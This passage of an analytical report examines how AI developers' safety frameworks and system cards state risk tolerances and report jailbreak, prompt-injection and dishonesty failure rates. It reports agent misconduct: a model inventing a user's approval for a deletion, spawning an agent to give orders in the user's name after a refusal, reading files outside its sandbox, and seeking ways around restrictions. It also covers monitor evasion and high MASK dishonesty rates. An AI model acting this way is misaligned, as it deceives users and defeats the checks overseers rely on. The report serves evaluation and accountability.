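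*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises two other approaches, which change what the constraint applies to. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores by comparing it with a reference distribution. In the simplest form, the new model may not be more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. This limits rare, severe harms, but only relative to the reference, so a harmful reference permits a harmful model. SafeDPO (2025) returns to a constraint on each reply. It treats an unsafe reply as unacceptable however helpful it is, and trains the model on comparisons in which the safe reply is always preferred to the unsafe one. This objective is as strict as Dai and colleagues' first equation, but the model learns it from a finite set of labelled examples, so only a test can show how often the model fails.

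### How common is the gap?

These are prominent examples rather than a sample, so they cannot show how often papers state one tolerance and test another. The nearest thing to a survey is a pilot by Navaie, who coded ten alignment papers for five practices:

| Practice | Share of the ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
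| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0% | 0–28% |
| Discusses residual risk or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

Navaie coded all the papers alone, so we don't know whether a second person would have given the same answers. The 40% also depends heavily on which papers were in the pilot. Three papers on red-teaming or safety evaluation and one on robustness reported worst-case results. The four RLHF papers and the two on models' internal workings did not. With a different mix of topics, the figure could have been 20% or 80%.

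Navaie considers the absence of independent verification the strongest finding, because even the top of the interval, 28%, would mean that the practice is uncommon. That inference holds only if the ten papers are representative. The measure also counts a replication, outside audit or external red-team study only if the paper itself cites one, so it misses replications done after publication. The true rate could therefore be higher than the pilot's estimate, although probably not by much, because replications earn little credit in this field.

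The 90% is only somewhat encouraging, because a paper qualified if it had a substantive discussion of its limitations, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie found almost none that kept a structured record of uncertainties or put a number on the remaining risk. Alignment papers generally acknowledge that their results have limits, but they seldom state how large a failure rate those limits leave open.

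Navaie is now coding at least 30 papers with a second coder. That should narrow the intervals, but none of the five measures compares a paper's stated goal with the tolerance in its experiments. No representative measurement of that gap across the literature seems to exist. A coder could make one by recording, for each paper, the kind of information in this table:

| Work | Goal | Quantity tested | Result | Type of gap |
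|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Not a single catastrophic failure | Injuries among random snippets that pass the filter; time to fool it | About 1 in 37,000; 26 minutes with a tool | Size; conditions |
| Sharma and colleagues | No universal jailbreaks | Success of 10,000 machine-written attacks | 4.4% | Unit; conditions |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | No universal jailbreaks | Detailed answers to all eight target questions | None in over 1,700 hours | Size |
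| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Detect deception by a model | Share caught when 1% of ordinary chats raise an alarm | 95–99% | Conditions (base rate) |
| Ray and colleagues | Robots never injure people while learning | Average unsafe steps per simulated episode, with a limit of 25 | Best method slightly over the limit | Proxy; decision rule |
| Wagner and colleagues | No safety violations | Share of simulated episodes without one | 66–100% | Size; proxy |
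| Dai and colleagues | No harmful content in replies | Average harm score in training; share of harmful replies in the test | 2.45% harmful | Size; proxy; decision rule |

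## What level of risk do developers' policies accept?

An AI company's safety framework states how much risk the company will accept when it decides whether to release a model. A complete statement would include a probability, a severity, a unit such as "per year", and a test that could show the company had broken its own rule. AI companies usually publish only a severity. The British nuclear limit, a one-in-10,000 risk of death per plant-year, includes all but the test.

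### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping novices create known biological threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, OpenAI also promises to meet this standard during development.

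OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To "sufficiently minimize" a risk is to make it small enough, but OpenAI does not define the phrase or publish a probability that would be small enough. Two executives could sincerely sign the policy even if one would accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that the model enables an attack killing 10,000 people, and the other only one in a million. The first works out to an average of ten deaths a year, and the second to one a century.

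OpenAI sets numbers internally. For each safeguard, its staff choose a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. The framework lists possible measurements, such as the results of public jailbreak bounties and the time taken to patch a known jailbreak, but no threshold values, so outsiders can't tell what standard the safeguards must meet. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, although OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

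OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to lower them quietly. But the committee already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides which safeguards are sufficient, so safeguards that fall short one year could become sufficient the next because a competitor was careless.

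In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new one requires risks to "remain within acceptable levels" and covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than thousands of deaths. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm in all three areas, but the published tiers describe only what a model can do. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new tier by making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

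Under the newer document, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty about a model's abilities then leads to more safeguards.

OpenAI first had to apply "sufficiently minimize" to a Critical model in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. As part of the evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring, so 8.5% is not the failure rate of the whole system. OpenAI did not publish that combined rate, or the refusal rate below which it would have held Astra back, so nobody outside the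 company can tell whether 80% would have been enough. The policy evidently had some force, though, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

### The SaferAI scores

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have frameworks too. According to METR, all twelve policies that existed in late 2025 aim to keep risk at "an acceptable level", which leaves each company to decide what is acceptable.

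Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored these companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in all. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

Every company, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without a stated probability, outsiders had no accepted rate of harm to check the companies against.

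A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, three times the median, so competitors already do much of what a typical framework lacks. There is less to copy in risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes tolerances, where the best practices combined would score only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed.

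The scores have limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a company that openly accepted a one-in-ten yearly chance of a mass killing could score well on stating its tolerance. The percentages depend on the weights and the scorers' judgment, and the ideal framework behind them comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the scorers. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little. The finding that all twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance is more reliable, since no plausible change in the weights would make those scores good. But it describes policies from 2025, and at least two of the companies have since published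 new ones.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, contains two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a public benchmark. xAI kept both limits in its December revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

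xAI's figures of one in 20 and one in two are decision thresholds rather than risk tolerances. xAI published no estimate of how likely a weapons attack or a loss of control would be for a model that only just met them, and it didn't explain why it chose them.

The limit on restricted questions does not specify a number of questions or a confidence level. If the set had 100 questions, a model that answered four would pass, but the upper bound on its true rate would be 8.9%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate was under 5%, the model could answer at most one. The limit also gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a one in 20 chance of working, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of an answer. However, each restricted topic covers only a step toward a weapon, such as getting around export controls on equipment, so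 one answer would not be enough to produce a working weapon.

Outsiders cannot run this test because the questions are internal, so they depend on xAI to report the result. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states only that xAI's input filter refused "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That may well mean more than 95%, but readers cannot confirm it.

MASK is easier to check. Testers ask the model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask again in a separate, neutral conversation, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the benchmark has 1,000 questions, so a model could lie on 499 of them and still meet the limit.

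xAI's calculation also makes the limit looser than it looks. A question on which the model has no consistent belief cannot count as a lie, but it still counts toward the total. If a model had consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicted those beliefs on 430, its rate would be 43%, even though it lied on 54% of the questions where it could have lied.

### A coding model over the limit

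Six days after setting the limits, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. With 1,000 questions, chance would shift that rate by only about three percentage points either way, so the model was clearly over the 50% limit.

xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. The company added that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It acknowledged in the same card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot. It did not mention the limit.

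The explanation has some merit if the worry is that users will believe false statements, since programmers can often check code by running it. But xAI had adopted the MASK limit as a safeguard against loss of control, and a coding agent has more ways to cause that than a chatbot does because it edits files and executes commands. Stein-Perlman's online critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, likewise questions whether any serious analysis of loss of control would leave out coding agents, and points out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own policy.

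Stein-Perlman also objects that MASK is a poor measure of loss-of-control risk. A model could lie when an instruction pushes it to and still stop when someone switches it off, or it could answer every MASK question honestly and then hide what it was doing during a long task. xAI claimed only that deception "may heighten" the risk of losing control, and warned that a model might change its behaviour if it recognized a test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that people could keep control of a model, and a limit of one in two, which Stein-Perlman calls "comically bad", does not require a low score.

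This criticism was possible only because xAI had published a number. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that the company had released a model its policy ruled out. If OpenAI released a model whose risks were not "sufficiently" minimized, nobody could tell by checking it against a figure in OpenAI's framework.

The next model showed another weakness in the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can reason before answering or skip the reasoning to save time. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. The model therefore passed in one mode and failed in the other, and xAI's framework did not specify which mode counted. Even the passing result was close to the limit, since its upper bound on 1,000 questions would be just under 50%.

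### How the numbers disappeared

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains neither limit and does not mention MASK. It requires risks to be "within acceptable levels" and leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but the document contains no tiers. The sentence also appears word for word in OpenAI's framework from a month earlier, which does go on to list its tiers.

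| Policy | Severity | Published test result that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions; dishonest at least 1 time in 2 on MASK |
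| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | The same two limits |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | None |

None of the five policies gives an acceptable probability of these harms, so none needs a unit such as "per year".

xAI did not explain the change in the new framework. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments seemed to weaken between versions. They warned that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat. Here both readings are possible. Dropping the MASK limit could be sensible if xAI had come to agree that the benchmark was a poor proxy for loss of control. That would not explain dropping the limit on weapons questions, which measures something much closer to the harm.

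The company may still have limits that it does not publish. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, reports that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for knowledge useful in making weapons. The public framework contains no such thresholds, so readers cannot tell what scores the model had to stay below.

The company still runs a version of the honesty test. Its reported rates have fallen sharply:

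| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The 43% and 27% rates can be fairly compared because xAI reported them together from the same modified test. It attributed the improvement partly to the newer model being better at following instructions. The later fall from 27% to 0.67% is not a fair comparison, because for Grok 4.5 xAI changed the grading so that a model that is obviously playing a role no longer counts as lying. That correction is reasonable, since an actor who reads out a false line is not deceiving anyone. It also supports Stein-Perlman's objection, because it means the earlier limit applied to a mixture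 of lying and acting. The published rates don't show how much of the later fall comes from the new grading and how much from a more honest model.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the new rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rate then nearly tripled, from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Both rates are low and the rise may not matter, but the company has not published a level at which it would. Keeping the old limit would not have helped, because under the new grading a model could have 25 times Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate and still pass. A numerical limit needs revising whenever the test changes, and readers need to see both the old and new versions to tell whether the revision made it stricter.

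### The dispute over numerical tolerances

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state their risk tolerances explicitly. First, a company that states no tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have difficulty examining it. Second, a stated tolerance gives outsiders a reference point, so they can notice if the company later weakens it. For example, anyone who compares the December and June versions of xAI's framework can see that two limits were removed. If OpenAI privately relaxed its idea of "sufficient", outsiders could not detect the change by comparing documents.

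Numbers could also let regulators and customers compare companies, but only if the companies measured the same thing. The figures from xAI and OpenAI do not show which company accepts more risk, even though xAI's limit of one in 20 is lower than the 8.5% of requests that Astra failed to refuse in a test. xAI's limit applies to biology and chemistry questions, while OpenAI's figure comes from deliberate attempts to get around a model's refusals in cybersecurity.

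The main counterargument is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. xAI writes in its current framework that it is difficult to predict how likely particular loss-of-control scenarios are. Misuse presents a similar problem. A simple estimate of the yearly chance of an attack might multiply the number of people who try, the chance that the model gives each of them important help, and the chance that the help leads to a successful attack. Suppose the best guess for the product is one in 100,000, but each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low. The true figure could then be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100 million. A company that claimed to have met a tolerance of one in 50,000 would be reporting its guesses with false precision.

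This is a strong objection to publishing the estimate without its range, but a weaker one to publishing the tolerance, because a company can decide how much risk it would accept before it can measure how much there is. The company might then be unable to show that it meets its own tolerance. It would have to wait for better evidence or admit that it accepts more risk than it had stated, and the public would benefit from knowing either.

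Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure was rough too, but the service record of aircraft gave regulators a reason to keep it. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so a badly chosen number could go uncorrected for years. It could also falsely reassure people. For example, a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would have met xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control.

Companies also have reason to avoid numbers because outsiders can more easily tell when a precise promise is broken. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The MASK limit had embarrassed xAI within a week, which would have given any company in its position an incentive to drop its limits, though xAI has not given this as its reason.

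xAI's December framework kept the numbers but left room for exceptions. The company wrote there that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark, for instance if a model with dangerous hacking skills went only to trusted defenders. An exception of this kind is compatible with a numerical limit if the company announces when it uses it. Grok Code Fast 1 would have been a less damaging case if xAI had written that the model was over the limit and that it was releasing it anyway, for stated reasons.

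The objection about poor risk models applies much more to catastrophes than to safeguards, because a developer can count how often a specified set of attacks gets past its filters but not how often people lose control of an advanced model. OpenAI's framework already requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. OpenAI could publish those thresholds without estimating the probability of any catastrophe, perhaps leaving out details that would help attackers.

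## What failure rates do system cards report?

Developers report how often their models give harmful answers or obey hostile instructions. Three system cards from 2026 contain enough of these counts to compare: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and xAI's card for Grok 4.20. All three companies have since published cards for newer models, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

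Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users. Most of the tests run without the production safeguards. Some compare the model on its own with the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, which starts every conversation with standing instructions called a "system prompt".

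The table gives every result as a failure rate. "Missing" means the card's text does not give the item alongside the result. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The row for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Anthropic's card, which compares rival models on one set of injection attacks.

| Model and test | Stated goal | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Trials | Interval | Attempts allowed | Production safeguards on? |
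|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, harmful requests | Decline or safely redirect | Reply helps with the harm | 5.33%; 0.47% on claude.ai | Missing | ±0.73 points; ±0.08 on claude.ai | 1 | No |
| Grok 4.20, harmful requests | Refuse clear intent to break the law | Model assists | 0.00 | "Several thousand" | Missing | 1 | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, malicious coding tasks | Refuse | Model does not refuse | 9.7% | 610 (61 prompts, 10 runs each) | Missing | 1 | No |
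| Grok 4.20, malicious agent tasks (AgentHarm) | Refuse clear intent to break the law | Model assists | 0.30 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Claude Fable 5.1, child-safety conversations | Behave appropriately throughout | Any inappropriate reply | 16%; 0% on claude.ai | Missing | ±6 points; missing on claude.ai | 1 conversation | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Prevent prompt injection | Model obeys the attacker | 0.1%; 1.0% | 1,804 attacks | Missing | 1; 15 | Partly |
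| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Resist malicious instructions | Model obeys the attacker | 8.5% | 1,810 attacks | Missing | 15 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompt injection (Gray Swan) | None in Anthropic's card | Model obeys the attacker | 9.2% | 1,804 attacks | Missing | 15 | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own prompt injections | Resist malicious instructions | Model obeys the attacker | 0.21% | Missing | Missing | 1 | Missing |
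| Grok 4.20, prompt injection (AgentDojo) | Resist prompt injection | Model obeys the attacker | 0.33 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra, office tasks | Finish without unintended consequences | Unauthorised purchase, data leak or similar | 3.0% | Missing | Missing | 1 | Partly |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's internal traffic | Respect restrictions | Monitor flags a workaround | Under 0.01% | Missing | Missing | Not applicable | Internal controls |

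### What the margins of error mean

Anthropic prints a margin of error for most of its tests on harmful conversations, which is good practice and lets readers work out some of the information it leaves out. Readers can see how the company calculates the margins from its test on election-related requests, one of the few with a stated size. The model failed on one of 300 harmful prompts, or 0.33%, and the card gives a margin of ±0.66 points, which matches the usual formula for a 95% interval.

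That formula assumes a bell curve and is inaccurate when the failure rate is near zero. For the election test, it gives an upper limit of about 1%, while the exact binomial method gives 1.8%. If a model never fails, the formula gives a margin of zero, and Anthropic prints no margin beside its perfect scores.

Fable 5.1 had no failures on claude.ai in child safety tests where a simulated user gradually steers a conversation toward harm. Without the claude.ai system prompt, the model failed in 16% of conversations, with a margin of ±6 points, which corresponds to roughly 140 independent conversations. If Anthropic ran a similar number on claude.ai, the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 2%. The system prompt clearly helps, but other companies that build on the model have to write their own, as Anthropic advises them to.

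xAI's card has no separate result for child safety. OpenAI has a set of tests for users under 18, on matters such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and reports improvement in all six categories. Those tests concern how the model treats teenagers, which is a different question from whether an adult can get its help in abusing a child.

Anthropic's tables on malicious use of agents include no margins of error. In one test, the model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with its usual system prompt but without additional safeguards. Testers sent each of 61 malicious requests ten times, and the model failed to refuse 9.7% of the time. If all 610 results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 12%. If the model always treated the same request the same way, the test would give only 61 independent results, and the interval would run from about 4% to 20%.

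Anthropic does publish unflattering comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model compared, and that it helped most often with legitimate security work.

### Grok 4.20's 0.00

For Grok 4.20, xAI reports a violation rate of 0.00 on "several thousand" harmful prompts. If there were 3,000 prompts, up to 14 failures would still round to 0.00. The upper bound on the true failure rate would be 0.1% with no failures and 0.73% with 14. If the chat assistant's developer reported the same 0.00, the million dangerous requests the assistant receives each year could lead to up to about 1,000 harmful answers if the test had no failures, or 7,300 if it had 14.

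Rounding also obscures how Grok 4.20 compares when it runs as a single agent and as several agents together. The card reports a violation rate under jailbreaks of 0.01 for the single agent and 0.02 for the group. The unrounded rates could have been 1.4% and 1.6%, which are nearly the same, or 0.6% and 2.4%, a fourfold difference.

The rates are far higher when Grok uses tools to carry out tasks. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok's violation rate was 0.30, even though xAI ran the test without jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, prompt injection attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.33. xAI accurately writes that Grok "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm. But the 0.00 rate applies only to single chat messages, and agents can do more damage than chatbots because they carry out requests.

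The chat violation rate also stayed at 0.00 under system-level jailbreaks. In an automated audit of agents, however, Grok cooperated with misuse at a rate of 0.18, which rose to 0.32 when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI attributes the rise to Grok having become better at following system prompts. The corresponding rate for the older Grok 4 was 0.16.

xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 does not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. Readers cannot check this against the refusal, AgentHarm and AgentDojo results, because the table that contains them has no figures for any earlier model.

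### A hundred attempts against GPT-6 Astra

In its own tests of indirect prompt injection, OpenAI found that Astra resisted the attack in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the older rate.

The harm depends heavily on whether attempts are independent. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends one email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, where AI agents summarise the mail. With a failure rate of 0.21%, about two agents would obey on average. If the agents responded independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one obeyed, but rarely more than a handful would. If they all responded identically, the email would have a 0.21% chance of working on all thousand and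 would otherwise work on none. In that case, an attacker who could test emails privately would keep trying new ones until one worked, and send only that one.

Results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, provide a partial check. It built a benchmark from successful attacks in 37 scenarios, and Anthropic reports how often an attacker gets through with one attempt and with 15:

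| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The difference for Fable 5.1 could come from rounding, but for the other two models the independence formula predicts too many successes, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The error grows with the number of attempts. When an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, it should have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios, but it did so in 27.

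The 19% for Astra is therefore probably too high for someone who repeats ready-made attacks in one randomly chosen situation, but it may be far too low for someone who learns from each failure.

Astra also did worse on Gray Swan's attacks than on OpenAI's. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts means that at least 0.57% of single attempts succeed on average. That is nearly three times the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's internal test, so the 99.79% success rate there depends partly on whose attacks OpenAI used.

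Fable 5.1's 1.0% is much lower than Astra's 8.5% or Gemini's 9.2%, but the test conditions differed. Astra had its safeguards on, Fable had its misuse filters on but its injection detectors off, and Gray Swan tested other companies' models through public services that may include safeguards. Anthropic also warns that models tend to do worse on this benchmark if competition contestants had targeted them, so it left such models, including some older Claude models, out of its comparison.

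OpenAI avoids the independence problem in a separate test of jailbreaks. An automated attacker converses with the model, adjusts its strategy after each answer, and gets n attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes as n grows, which directly shows how much persistence helps this attacker. Few other results in these cards correspond as closely to a goal such as "never helps build a weapon".

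### Filters and fallbacks

One of the worst figures in Anthropic's card comes from a test in which Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios that it then used for the test. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. But when Fable's filters detect a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself.

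This doesn't establish that Fable would have resisted the other attacks, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached it. Anthropic reports the failure rate for the whole system, which customers need. It also reports which model failed, so readers can compare Fable with its predecessor.

Turning on the injection detectors cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. When the same kind of attacker targeted Fable agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%). Readers therefore need to know the task, the attacker and the safeguards to interpret a prompt injection rate for Fable 5.1.

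Anthropic's best result was for web-browsing agents with all safeguards on. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, and about 2.7% if the outcome depended entirely on the scenario.

Testing only the full system can hide the failure of one of its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's newer model that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when the external classifiers were off. With production safeguards on, every version refused every such request, so tests of the full system alone would not have shown that the early version's safety on this task depended almost entirely on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the finding, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused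 every request even without the classifiers.

### Tests built from earlier failures

Some published failure rates are much higher than users would ordinarily see. OpenAI builds its "production benchmarks" from conversations that resemble difficult cases in real use, and chose cases where existing models were not yet responding well. The company states in the card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 10% failure rate on such a test could correspond to one in 10,000 in ordinary use, or one in a million, depending on how often such conversations occur.

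Anthropic's main test of harmful requests is also strict because its graders count a reply as harmful if it includes practical detail, even if the reply discourages the act. In one failed case, the bare model declined to give an injection dose for a drug but explained how to inject more safely, as many doctors who work with drug users would. The 5.33% failure rate includes replies like this. Anthropic chose strict grading to see more kinds of possible failure.

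Choosing old failures as test questions can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 1% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the test uses only conversations on which the older model failed, the older model's failure rate is 100% and the newer one's is about 1%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it always favours the newer model.

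OpenAI acknowledges this in its test of known jailbreaks, saying that lower refusal rates for older models are "expected" because attackers designed the prompts to defeat them. OpenAI reported a refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this effect may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra omits the caveat. It describes the model as "significantly more robust" and "significantly safer" than Sol and gives no failure rate for either.

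A simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff provides better evidence of improvement, because OpenAI did not choose the tasks for their difficulty. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The overview does not state the number of flags, so the drop could be from 1,000 to 500 or from 10 to 5.

The tests of unauthorised actions are also deliberately hard. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and 3.0% of its tasks ended in an unwanted outcome, compared with 8.0% for Sol. For unauthorised transactions alone, Astra's rate was 4.3%. In these tests, the agents had OpenAI's standard rules on when to ask the user for confirmation. Without those rules, Sol's overall rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%. The rules more than halved Sol's rate, but without the number of trials for Astra, a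 reader cannot tell whether its smaller drop was due to chance.

In two other tests, Astra never broke a restriction. It did not try to get around a second model that had blocked its actions, and it ignored planted opportunities to cheat on very hard hacking problems. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations. In the revised card, OpenAI warns that a zero in the cheating test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and cites broader tests in which Astra sometimes failed. For example, when Astra met a warning or an access restriction partway through a task, it looked for a way around it in 19% of trials. A zero in the earlier tests needs a similar caution beside it.

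### Fewer than one completion in 10,000

Anthropic also monitors its internal traffic and reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single stretches of model output). In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it. In another, a second agent refused to post a review without an order from the user. The model then started a new agent and gave it the order in the user's name. An automatic filter blocked the attempt.

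Anthropic reports the rate without the number of completions it monitored. If it monitored ten million, fewer than 0.01% means fewer than 1,000 workarounds, and if it monitored a billion, fewer than 100,000. Counting by completion also makes the rate look smaller than counting by task would. An agent might produce 100 completions in a single task, and if each workaround happened in a different task, 0.01% of completions would be 1% of tasks. The monitored traffic mixes tests with ordinary work by staff, so the figure doesn't give a separate rate for either.

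The monitor counts only the workarounds it catches, and the ones it misses probably differ from those. In the case of the refused review, the model had written out why the other agent refused and how a new one might be persuaded. A workaround without that kind of explanation would be harder to spot. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

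Outsiders have also found failures that Anthropic's own tests missed. A testing partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit its access. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity. It also accepts that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well.

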